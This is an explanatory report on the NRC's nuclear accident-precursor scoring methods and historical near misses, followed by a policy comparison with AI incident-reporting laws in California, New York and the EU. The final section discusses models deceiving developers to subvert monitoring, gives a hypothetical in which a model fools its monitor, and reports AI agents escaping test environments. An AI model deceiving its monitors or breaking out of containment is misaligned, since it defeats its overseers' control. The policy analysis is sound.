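If equipment was degraded or unavailable but there was no initiating event, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP). This takes two estimates of the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per year. One is for the plant in its normal state and the other is for the plant with the fault. The calculation is roughly:

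ΔCDP = (raised frequency − normal frequency) × exposure time

The exposure time is how long the fault lasted. Suppose that a plant's normal core damage frequency is 1×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years, and that losing a generator raises it to 5×10⁻⁵. (These figures are also invented.) If the generator was unavailable for 94 days, the ΔCDP is:

(5×10⁻⁵ − 1×10⁻⁵) × 94/365 ≈ 1×10⁻⁵

The fault therefore added about one chance in 100,000 of core damage.

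The exposure time is often the hardest part to work out, because standby equipment can break without anyone noticing. Under the NRC handbook, if a generator broke at the end of its last successful test, the analyst counts all the time since then. If it could have broken at any time since then, for instance through corrosion, the analyst counts half. The analyst usually adds the time spent on repairs. In the example, counting 47 days instead of 94 would halve the score to about 5×10⁻⁶.

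A generator can also count as failed while it is still passing its tests. In SPAR models, safety equipment generally has to run for 24 hours after an accident begins, but a routine test may last only a few hours. In the handbook's example, a component runs for four hours in each monthly test and breaks down at the end of September, after a total of 36 hours. If it deteriorated only while running, it had at most 24 hours of running time left throughout the last six months. The exposure time is therefore six months, even though the component passed most of its tests in that period.

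Analysts usually limit the exposure time to one year, even if the fault dates from the plant's construction. A design error that lasted 20 years can therefore get the same ΔCDP as one that lasted a year. Under the handbook, analysts should mention the longer duration separately. The NRC also publishes an annual ASP index of the total risk from precursors, which counts long-lasting faults over their full duration.

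The score also depends on which hazards the model includes. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its SPAR models in December 2017, and analysts began to consider high winds for degraded conditions in 2020. Most of the models still do not include fires or floods inside the plant. For those, the analyst uses the company's risk studies to judge more roughly whether the hazard would raise the score above the threshold.

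If the reactor shut down while equipment was degraded, the analyst does both calculations and uses the higher result. Adding the results would count the same failure twice.

### Failures with a shared cause

The invented CCDP example allowed for common-cause failure by giving generator B a 2 percent chance of failing after A had failed, compared with A's normal 1 percent. In a real analysis, the adjustment can be much larger.

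The NRC handbook works through an example with three diesel generators, any one of which would be enough for the plant. Each generator has a 2.7 percent chance of failing to run for as long as necessary. Industry data suggest that about 98.6 percent of such failures affect only one generator, 1.1 percent affect two and 0.35 percent affect all three. If the failures were independent, all three generators would fail about 2 times in 100,000. Common causes add about 10.5 in 100,000, so they account for most of the risk.

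Now suppose that one generator has failed. The probability that common causes leave the plant without the other two rises about 37-fold, from 1.05×10⁻⁴ to 3.9×10⁻³. Most of the new figure comes from the 0.35 percent of failures that affect all three generators. Before the failure, the analyst multiplied that 0.35 percent by the 2.7 percent chance of a generator failing. The analyst now leaves out the 2.7 percent because the failure has already happened.

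If the first generator is out for planned maintenance, the figure is only about 2.5×10⁻⁴, because maintenance, unlike a failure, does not suggest that anything is wrong with the others.

The NRC does not lower the score when a plant tests its other generators after a failure and finds that they work, although people often cite such tests as evidence that there was no common cause. The NRC reasons that common-cause failures are rare, so the other generators would normally pass even if there had been a small but important chance of a shared fault. Giving credit for the tests would also conflict with the failure memory approach, in which equipment that worked still had a chance of failing.

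This approach ignores real evidence about those particular generators, but the score would be inconsistent if it counted this one kind of success as certain and not others. The NRC accepts that its adjusted probabilities can be too high or too low, but argues that leaving them unadjusted after a failure would always underestimate the risk. It also regards common-cause adjustments and estimates of human error as the main ways a risk model can reflect organizational problems such as poor maintenance.

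The models have two known weaknesses in how they treat common-cause failures. They leave out causes that affect different systems, such as a defect in a type of valve that several systems use, which can make scores too low. Some models also treat similar equipment at neighboring reactors as if it were at one reactor, which can make scores too high. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 percent involved similar components at more than one reactor. Until the NRC has better estimates, analysts are to multiply the figures for these cases by 0.1.

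### Outages that overlap

Multiple pieces of equipment can also be unavailable at the same time for unrelated reasons, which the NRC calls a windowed event. For example, one diesel generator may have an undetected fault while another is out for maintenance. Each outage might be minor by itself, but together they could leave the plant without emergency power.

To score such an event, the analyst splits the exposure time into periods. In an example from the NRC, one generator cannot run for 15 days, and the other is out for maintenance during 7 of them. The analyst calculates the ΔCDP separately for the 8 days with one generator out and the 7 days with both out, then adds the results.

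The overlap can account for most of the score. Suppose again that the core damage frequency is normally 1×10⁻⁵ a year and rises to 5×10⁻⁵ with one generator missing, and that it rises to 1×10⁻³ with both missing. The 8 days with one generator missing contribute about 9×10⁻⁷ and the 7 days with both missing contribute about 1.9×10⁻⁵, for a total of about 2×10⁻⁵. If the analyst had overlooked the maintenance and treated all 15 days as the loss of one generator, the score would have been about 1.6×10⁻⁶, a twelfth as high.

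SPAR models already include an allowance for maintenance, so the analyst has to avoid counting it twice. The allowance is that a generator is unavailable for testing or maintenance about 1.5 percent of the time, or roughly 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was out for maintenance for 15 of those hours, the allowance already covers the overlap. Seven days out of 15 is far more than the allowance, so the analyst has to calculate that case separately.

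Analysts find most overlaps by searching the plant's other LERs, going back no more than a year. The search has a serious gap because plants do not usually file an LER when one train fails in a system that has several. Inspection reports and conversations with NRC regional staff fill part of the gap. An analyst may also finish scoring an event before the plant files the LER that reveals an overlap, and the program does not redo finished analyses. An analyst can still find the overlap when reviewing the later LER, if that LER passes the initial screening.

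### What the scores mean

The ASP program and the NRC's inspectors use closely related scales. When inspectors find that a company's poor performance caused a problem, the NRC uses its Significance Determination Process to give the finding a color based on its risk. The table combines the NRC's definitions of the colors and the ASP categories.

| Score | ASP category | Color of an inspection finding |
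|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or higher | Significant precursor | Red |

A score that falls exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher category. The program first used a numerical threshold, one in a million, for the events of 1987. The NRC treats a score of 10⁻⁴ as important because it is generally higher than the probability of core damage that most plants' risk assessments estimate for a whole year of operation. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

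For initiating events, the threshold is either 10⁻⁶ or the CCDP that the plant would have if it lost feedwater or the condenser and could not restore it, whichever is higher. During normal operation, the feedwater system supplies the water that carries heat away from the reactor, and the condenser turns the used steam back into water. The NRC uses this threshold to exclude ordinary emergency shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked.

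An event at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shows how much the floor can exclude. On March 21, 2024, a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, which cut off offsite power to one of the plant's safety-related electrical buses, and a diesel generator took over. The plant's fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. Meanwhile, a problem with the feedwater controls sent too much water to the steam generators. This cooled the reactor and lowered the pressure enough to trigger an emergency injection signal, but the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water.

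The ASP analyst calculated a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 6×10⁻⁶ for the Waterford fire, according to the NRC. Waterford's threshold is 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor. Four months later, South Texas 1 lost offsite power. That event had a lower CCDP of 4×10⁻⁶, but it was a precursor because it exceeded that plant's threshold.

The program therefore counts precursors using a risk threshold that varies with the type of event and, for initiating events, with the plant. The floor for initiating events saves analysts from studying routine shutdowns, but it is highest at the plants where losing normal heat removal is most dangerous, so an event at one of those plants has to score higher to count. The threshold for degraded conditions is 10⁻⁶ at every plant.

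### Borrowing scores from inspectors

The ASP program often adopts the result of an inspection finding instead of doing its own analysis. ASP and the inspection program both use SPAR models and the same handbook, so repeating the work would usually add little. According to the NRC, ASP analysts normally need their own analysis when inspectors found no deficiency, when the reactor shut down, or when the inspectors' evaluation left out an overlapping outage.

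A diesel generator failure at the two-reactor Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows why the program cannot rely on findings alone. The NRC had made a preliminary finding above Green and listed two precursors for 2023, one for each reactor. After reviewing the company's evaluation, it concluded that there had been no performance deficiency. That left no final finding to adopt, so the ASP program did its own analysis. The NRC reports that the scores were 1×10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the other. Both events remained precursors, since the generator's failure was just as dangerous whether or not the company was to blame.

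When the program adopts a finding, it records the color as the official result. This saves work but loses precision, since the most serious White finding can be almost ten times as risky as the least serious.

### The results for 2024

Plants issued 165 LERs in 2024. The initial screening removed 141 of them, or 85 percent, and ASP analysts examined the other 24. The proportion was nearly the same a year earlier, when the screening removed 119 of 138 LERs, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024).

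Of the 24 LERs that analysts examined, 16 did not describe precursors. The other eight described nine precursors, because one LER covered a generator failure that affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at Waterford, where a diesel generator had failed during a 24-hour test in October. The NRC lists no LER for that failure, so analysts would have missed it if they had read only LERs.

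Two of the ten precursors were initiating events, both at the South Texas plant, and eight were degraded conditions. Six of the degraded conditions involved diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Seven of the precursors were White findings, and two had numerical scores from the program's own analyses (4×10⁻⁶ and a preliminary 3×10⁻⁶). The tenth, involving the Waterford generator, had a preliminary finding above Green. The other nine were all in the lowest band for precursors, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

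The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) stated the same day that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, the category in which the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. This implies that the agency identified no precursor scoring 10⁻³ or higher that year.

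## What nuclear precursor reports caught and what they missed

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors, which are events with an estimated probability of core damage of at least one in a thousand. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators of Three Mile Island had not learned of the lesson when a similar failure destroyed their reactor. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, after nine other reactors had reported leaks in the same part.

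### The stuck valve of 1977

On September 24, 1977, a false signal closed a valve that supplied water to one of the plant's steam generators. With less heat leaving the reactor, pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure, opened nine times in rapid succession and then stuck open, so coolant kept escaping.

The emergency pumps started to replace the lost water. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators took this as a sign that the whole system was full, so they cut back the pumps. The reactor was actually losing water, and steam elsewhere in the system was pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer. After about 20 minutes, the operators realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and the fuel was unharmed.

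Davis-Besse reported the event to the NRC, and several people understood the danger. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, had written internal memos about the event. One warned that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. The engineers wanted the company to send new instructions to the plants with its reactors, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. In January 1978 an NRC official also pointed out that operators might make this mistake, but the NRC did not alert the plants either.

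On March 28, 1979, the Three Mile Island plant lost feedwater, and its pressurizer relief valve stuck open. According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Results, Trends, and Insights* (Hunter and Marksberry, 2004), the operators misjudged how much water was in the cooling system, shut off the emergency injection pumps too early, turned off the main coolant pumps and did not notice the open valve. The water fell below the top of the core, and the fuel broke down.

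The ASP program did not exist in 1977, and it published its first scores in June 1982, more than three years after the accident. An earlier score might not have helped much, since the people who studied the event already thought it was serious, but nobody had the duty to tell other plants.

It is also unclear whether a score would have made the event stand out. Hunter and Marksberry listed it at 7×10⁻², or 7 in 100. The NRC's 2024 list puts it at 10⁻³, which is 70 times lower and only just high enough to count as significant. Of the 16 events on the 2024 list from the start of 1977 to the accident, 11 score higher than the stuck valve. Only one event from that period scores higher on the 2004 list. Hunter and Marksberry caution that older scores may be too high by later standards and that scores within a factor of about three are hard to tell apart, but a factor of 70 is far outside that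 margin.

The NRC's summary of the 1977 event on both lists mentions the valve but not the operators' decision to cut back the pumps, which was the more important part of the warning. A similar failure at Crystal River in Florida in February 1980 shows why. A relief valve opened and stayed open after a power supply failed, and about 70 percent of the instruments that shared the supply stopped working or gave wrong readings. By then, every operator in the country had heard of Three Mile Island. The operator at Crystal River decided that there was too little information to justify stopping the emergency pumps and left them on. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment, but the core stayed covered.

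### The cavity of 2002

Control rods enter a pressurized water reactor through dozens of nozzles in its lid. Between December 2000 and November 2001, operators of nine reactors reported nozzles that had cracked and leaked, starting with Oconee 1 in South Carolina. Oconee 3 alone had nine bad nozzles. In August 2001 the NRC responded by asking the plants most likely to have cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002.

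The inspection found cracks on February 27. While repairing one of the nozzles in early March, workers discovered that boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten a cavity about six inches deep into the steel lid. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick still held back the coolant. Signs had appeared for years, including boric acid deposits on the lid and rust particles that clogged air filters in the containment, but the company had not traced them to their source.

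The plant filed an LER, and further searches revealed two more problems. In September 2002 the staff found that debris could clog the sump, the pit from which emergency pumps draw water after a large leak. In October they found that the high-pressure injection pumps might fail while pumping that water. If the liner had burst, the plant would have needed both the sump and the pumps, so the problems were much more dangerous in combination, and the ASP analysts scored them together.

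Davis-Besse's score was 6×10⁻³, or 6 in 1,000. The NRC sent the preliminary analysis out for peer review in September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery and six months after the plant had restarted. By then its analysts had not finished scoring the cracked nozzles at the other nine reactors. The 2024 list gives the same score for Davis-Besse and includes no later event.

The reporting system did better here than in 1977. Reports from other plants gave the NRC a reason to demand the inspection that exposed the cavity. But those reports described cracks, not corrosion on this scale, and the NRC accepted a delay in the inspection while only the liner was preventing a serious leak. The ASP score played no part in the discovery or repair.

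### The record from 2015 to 2024

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. It found no statistically significant trend in the number of precursors per year (p = 0.6). Chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 60 percent of the time.

The NRC also tested eight subgroups, such as losses of offsite power, and found a trend in only one. Precursors at boiling water reactors became less frequent, with a p-value of 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. That result may be due to chance, since nine independent tests with no real trends would produce at least one such result about 37 percent of the time. This figure is a rough guide because the NRC's groups overlap.

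Diesel generators may be an exception to the good news. They were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years of the decade, which ties the record set in 1990 to 1992. More reactors were running then, so the rate per reactor is higher now. The NRC noted the increase but found no significant trend over the full ten years.

One of the 16 was the Waterford failure of October 2024, which had an inspection finding but no LER. This may be because the reporting rule usually counts a fault found in a scheduled test only from the moment of the test, so a quick repair can keep the outage within the license's limits and no report is required. For the risk calculation, however, the NRC counted 94 days of exposure, which is how a failure too short to report can still qualify as a precursor.

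Counting precursors gives a minor event the same weight as a near-disaster. The NRC therefore also calculates the ASP index, which adds up the scores for a year and divides the total by the number of years of reactor operation. The index showed no significant trend either. Two of the decade's 74 precursors, both losses of offsite power, made up about 65 percent of the summed risk.

### What a flat trend can show

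The NRC concludes from the lack of rising trends that the industry's risk management and the NRC's own oversight remain effective. The data are too sparse to support so broad a conclusion, and annual counts vary widely. The NRC's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) records 13 precursors in 2017, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 6 in 2018.

By a rough calculation that assumes precursors occur independently, the 74 precursors would have to split about 28 to 46 between the two halves of the decade for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The test would probably have detected a doubling of the true rate between the halves, but it would have missed a 50 percent rise about 60 percent of the time.

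The data are even less informative about the most serious events, since two in ten years are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every 40 years to seven every ten years.

Precursors are not always independent. The blackout in the northeastern United States in August 2003 cut off power to nine plants at once, and the NRC's preliminary analysis counted eight of these events as precursors. Hunter and Marksberry found that precursors from power losses tripled in frequency between 1993 and 2004, but that there was no significant trend when the blackout was excluded.

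A flat total can also hide changes that cancel each other out. From 1993 to 2002 the overall rate had no significant trend, but precursors that scored between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ became less common while those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ became more common. Over the same period, precursors with an initiating event fell by a factor of seven, while degraded conditions doubled. More than half of the degraded conditions were design problems, which may have existed for years before anyone found them. A rise in such discoveries could mean that plants were getting worse or that engineers were looking harder.

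Comparisons over longer periods include more events but use less consistent methods. The 2024 list has 12 significant precursors from the 1980s, three from the 1990s, one from the 2000s and none since. That is a large decline, and plants have very likely become safer. But Sattison argues against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports, because the criteria for selecting events and the models for scoring them have changed so much. Even a record low can partly reflect the procedure. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, told the Commission that 1997 had only five precursors, the fewest since 1970, and that several factors might have contributed.

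The number of reports is an even worse measure of safety. Plants filed 3,861 LERs in 1981 and 370 in fiscal year 2013, according to Lochbaum's *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (2015). Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the number fell mostly because the NRC stopped requiring reports of many minor events.

### Events that the models left out

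A score can only include the accident paths in the model, and nobody can prove that a model, however detailed, has all of them. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation.

Hunter and Marksberry compared the precursors of 1994 to 2002 with each plant's own risk study and found that about 20 percent involved a starting event or a type of failure that the study had not explicitly modeled. The Davis-Besse cavity was one of them. At LaSalle in Illinois, concrete sealant that workers had injected into a water tunnel fouled the cooling systems. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, ice on the water intake screens disabled part of the emergency cooling water supply while a steam-driven pump was also unavailable.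 At Oconee, wrongly calibrated instruments would never have shown the water tank reaching the level at which operators were supposed to switch to the sump.

Wheatley and colleagues cite a higher figure from NRC data for 2000 to 2010, when the agency's models missed 30 percent of US precursors.

These figures support collecting reports as much as they count against the scores, since the NRC uses such cases to improve its models. The other 80 percent of precursors in Hunter and Marksberry's comparison involved failures that the risk studies had anticipated, which also gave those studies some support.

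Precursor analysis can reveal a gap in the risk models only if the gap first produces an event that somebody recognizes as important. The NRC reports that precursors from 2015 to 2024 revealed no new ways for components to fail. The models may now be nearly complete for ordinary equipment failures, or the remaining gaps may involve problems that rarely cause small events.

### Scores that came too late

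Lochbaum's main complaint is that the ASP program doesn't change what anyone does. He argues that by the time a score is ready, the plant and the rest of the industry have already made or planned the repairs. He knew of no ASP analysis that had uncovered a problem not already known months or years earlier, or that had sped up or delayed a repair.

Davis-Besse fits this description. The program was very slow for much of its history. It skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones, and didn't finish analyzing the skipped events until 1997. In 2005 its staff were still working on events from fiscal years 2003 and 2004, according to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

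The program has become much faster since then. The NRC's report for 2024 came out the following April, with final or preliminary results for all ten precursors. In a separate process for urgent decisions, the agency's analysts estimate the risk of an event within days so that managers can decide how large an inspection team to send. Unlike those analysts, the ASP staff can wait for the engineering studies.

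The NRC wants the program not only to prompt repairs but also to correct the risk models, check whether inspections are working, and point out risks that were not the company's fault. Inspection findings, which cover only poor performance by the company, accounted for 51 percent of the precursors from 2015 to 2024. The program's own analyses accounted for the rest, so without them the NRC would have recorded only about half as many precursors.

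Lochbaum concedes that the calculations can provide useful feedback on risk models. His criticism is strongest against the idea that a score protects the plant where the event happened, because that protection comes from the original report and the people who act on it. Sattison holds that, even for wider learning, analysis is useless unless it changes how companies design, run and maintain their plants. Published cases in which a score alone did so are hard to find.

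### Too few accidents to check the scores

If the scores are accurate, their sum should be roughly the number of accidents to expect. The scores on the NRC's 2024 list for 1973 to 1979, which exclude Three Mile Island, add up to about 0.96. One core damage accident happened in that period.

The match is encouraging but weak evidence. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 (4×10⁻¹) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 (3×10⁻¹). The values in the 2004 list are half as large for Browns Ferry and a third as large for Rancho Seco. A single accident would also be unsurprising if the correct total were 0.2 or 4.

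Researchers have made similar comparisons over longer periods. They divide the summed scores by the years of reactor operation to estimate how often core damage should occur, then compare the result with risk studies or actual accidents.

| Basis of the estimate | Core damage accidents per reactor-year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US precursors, 1969–1979 | 2.3×10⁻³ | Sattison |
| US precursors, 1980–1981 | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | Sattison |
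| US precursors since 1980 | 6×10⁻⁵ | Wheatley and colleagues |
| US plants' own risk studies | 6×10⁻⁵ on average, from 1×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁴ | Hunter and Marksberry |
| Actual accidents worldwide | 3.3×10⁻⁴ | Wheatley and colleagues |

The precursor estimate for the United States since 1980 agrees with the average of the plants' risk studies, but the two are not independent, because analysts score precursors with the same kind of model that the plants use. If both models leave out the same hazard, both estimates will be too low. Hunter and Marksberry also note that the sum omits events below the threshold, which makes it too low, and can count some risks twice, which makes it too high. Because of these and other limits, the NRC's staff had mainly used the scores to follow relative trends.

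The absence of accidents in the United States since 1979 does not settle what the true accident rate is. At 6×10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year, the 3,440 reactor-years in Wheatley and colleagues' data would produce 0.2 accidents on average, with about an 81 percent chance of none. If the true rate were five times higher, the chance of none would still be about 36 percent.

The worldwide rate is higher, but it is based on only five damaged reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. Wheatley and colleagues give it an error range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. They note that experts disagree about whether to count Chernobyl and whether to count Fukushima as three accidents or one.

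Wheatley and colleagues offer Fukushima Daini as an example of a true near miss. The tsunami that followed the March 2011 earthquake flooded both Daini and the nearby Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three cores melted at Daiichi, but Daini kept one of its four external power lines, and its staff managed to cool all four reactors. The comparison supports the basic idea behind precursor analysis, because one power line was a large part of the reason the same flood led to very different outcomes.

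Fukushima also shows that adding up precursors can understate the risk before a major accident. In Wheatley and colleagues' rough estimate for Japan, South Korea and India, the 2011 events at Fukushima Daiichi and Daini contribute 12.1×10⁻⁴ to the core damage frequency, while everything else in the region's history contributes 1.4×10⁻⁴. Before the tsunami, a regulator using this method would have seen only the smaller figure, which is about the same as for Western Europe. The near miss at Daini happened on the same day as the accident at Daiichi, so it gave no advance warning.

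## What AI laws require developers to report now

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies that build the most advanced AI models to report incidents. Most of the reporting requirements apply only when there is harm. The main exception is a clause in California's law, which New York has copied, about models that deceive their developers. None of the laws requires a company to report a weakened safeguard merely because it is weak.

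California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act with the nuclear rule. For New York, it lists the reporting deadline and the recipient of reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act in December 2025.

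| | NRC | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Degraded safeguards, among others | Harm, or deception that subverts controls | Same as California | Harm; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Testing and internal use | Tests and inspections count | Internal use counts; tests designed to elicit deception do not count as deception | Same definition as California | Disputed |
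| Deadline | Call within 8 hours for a degraded barrier, written report within 60 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | NRC | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
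| Analysis | NRC program screens every LER and analyzes the important ones | The office must review reports, by no set method | The office publishes annual reports | The company looks for the cause, under the Code; the Commission may investigate |
| Missing step | | A trigger for weak controls; a risk analysis by the state | Same as California | A trigger before harm; clear coverage of tests |

California and New York come closest to the nuclear rule, because a developer there can owe a report before anyone is hurt.

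### Harm as the trigger in California

SB 53 calls reportable events critical safety incidents. These include a death or injury caused by unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) or by loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

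If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody, the developer therefore does not have to report it as a loss of control. A nuclear rule written this way would require plant operators to report core damage only if the radiation hurt someone.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Unlike an LER, it does not have to give the cause or identify other safeguards that could have served the same purpose, so California's Office of Emergency Services would have to ask for both before it could score an event.

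Other developers will learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the office only has to publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. The 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse was a warning to other plants because of its details, which such a summary could easily leave out.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, which is something like a nuclear plant's technical specifications. The framework must cover, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it has no duty to report the violation. California could add a reporting duty modeled on the NRC's without defining any new safeguards, although developers might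 respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

It can also be hard to tell who has to report. The NRC licenses every plant, but AI developers often keep secret how much computing power they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet the law's computing threshold as of January 26, 2026.

### The clause on deception

SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

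Like the rule on degraded barriers, this clause concerns the protection itself, so it can apply even if nobody is hurt. The wording may even cover a failed attempt. But the clause depends on the model's behavior, not on the condition of the barrier as the nuclear rule does. If a developer's monitoring software has been off for a month, or a test machine has an open internet connection, the clause requires no report unless a model uses deception to exploit the fault. A model that breaks out through a software flaw may not have deceived anyone, in which case the clause would not require a report.

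It makes sense to exclude some evaluations because developers deliberately give models chances to deceive them. If developers had to report every successful deception, the state would receive mostly staged events. The NRC's exception for routine test failures is much narrower, since a plant must still report an excessive containment leak found in a planned test.

Suppose a test designed to elicit deception shows that a model can fool its monitor in 3 of 10 attempts, and the company has relied on that monitor to watch the model at work for months. A degraded-barrier rule would require the company to report the weakness in the monitor, which is real even though the deception was staged. SB 53 does not treat the test result as an incident, because it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The exclusion does not cover deception that turns up in a test of something else, such as hacking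 ability.

The requirement to show catastrophic risk probably excludes more incidents. SB 53 gives no baseline, number or method for deciding whether the risk has materially increased. Nuclear plant operators usually compare a fault with a preset limit, and the NRC assesses the risk after receiving the report. Under SB 53, developers must assess the risk first, and they have to report only if the increase is large enough.

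This leaves the company, instead of the regulator, to filter the episodes. The NRC's program also screens out most LERs, but the NRC receives them all first and can change its criteria later. California will not see the episodes that developers screen out. A single deception will seldom show a material increase in the chance of 50 deaths, so the state could miss a pattern of small episodes at several companies.

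The condition may also delay reports. The 15 days start when a developer discovers the incident, and the developer could argue that it has discovered nothing reportable until it finishes assessing the risk. The NRC accepted a similar delay for degraded barriers in 2024.

The state may still learn about some of what the clause excludes. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could report a weak monitor there if it had assessed the monitor and thought it worth including.

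SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its 2026 breach of Hugging Face. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such missed warnings. The test environment was already a degraded barrier, and a rule like the NRC's would have required OpenAI to report it weeks before the breach. SB 53 probably required no report in May, since nobody was hurt and leaving a test environment is not necessarily deception.

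SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the reporting duty without any action by California. The state may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

### What New York dropped

New York nearly required developers to report some failed safeguards. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

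*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that the final act uses California's definition instead. The earlier bill also let the developer judge the risk, but a failed control could have been reportable even if no model had deceived anyone. The final act sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, but without the earlier bill's trigger for failed controls, the state may never learn of a failure that had no obvious effects.

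### Serious incidents in the European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and the measures taken to correct them. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
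- serious harm to property or the environment

As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred and does not include near misses.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is somewhat broader. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model's weights leave the company. Losing the weights removes an important safeguard, and the company has to report it even if nobody has misused them yet. Reports on serious incidents should also include information about related near misses, but the Code doesn't require companies to report a near miss that no serious incident follows.

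Companies have had to decide for themselves what counts as serious. OpenAI filed one report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), but the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

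### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

The Commission's power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began on August 2, 2026. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

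In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was asking about the condition of this barrier after it had failed.

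On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

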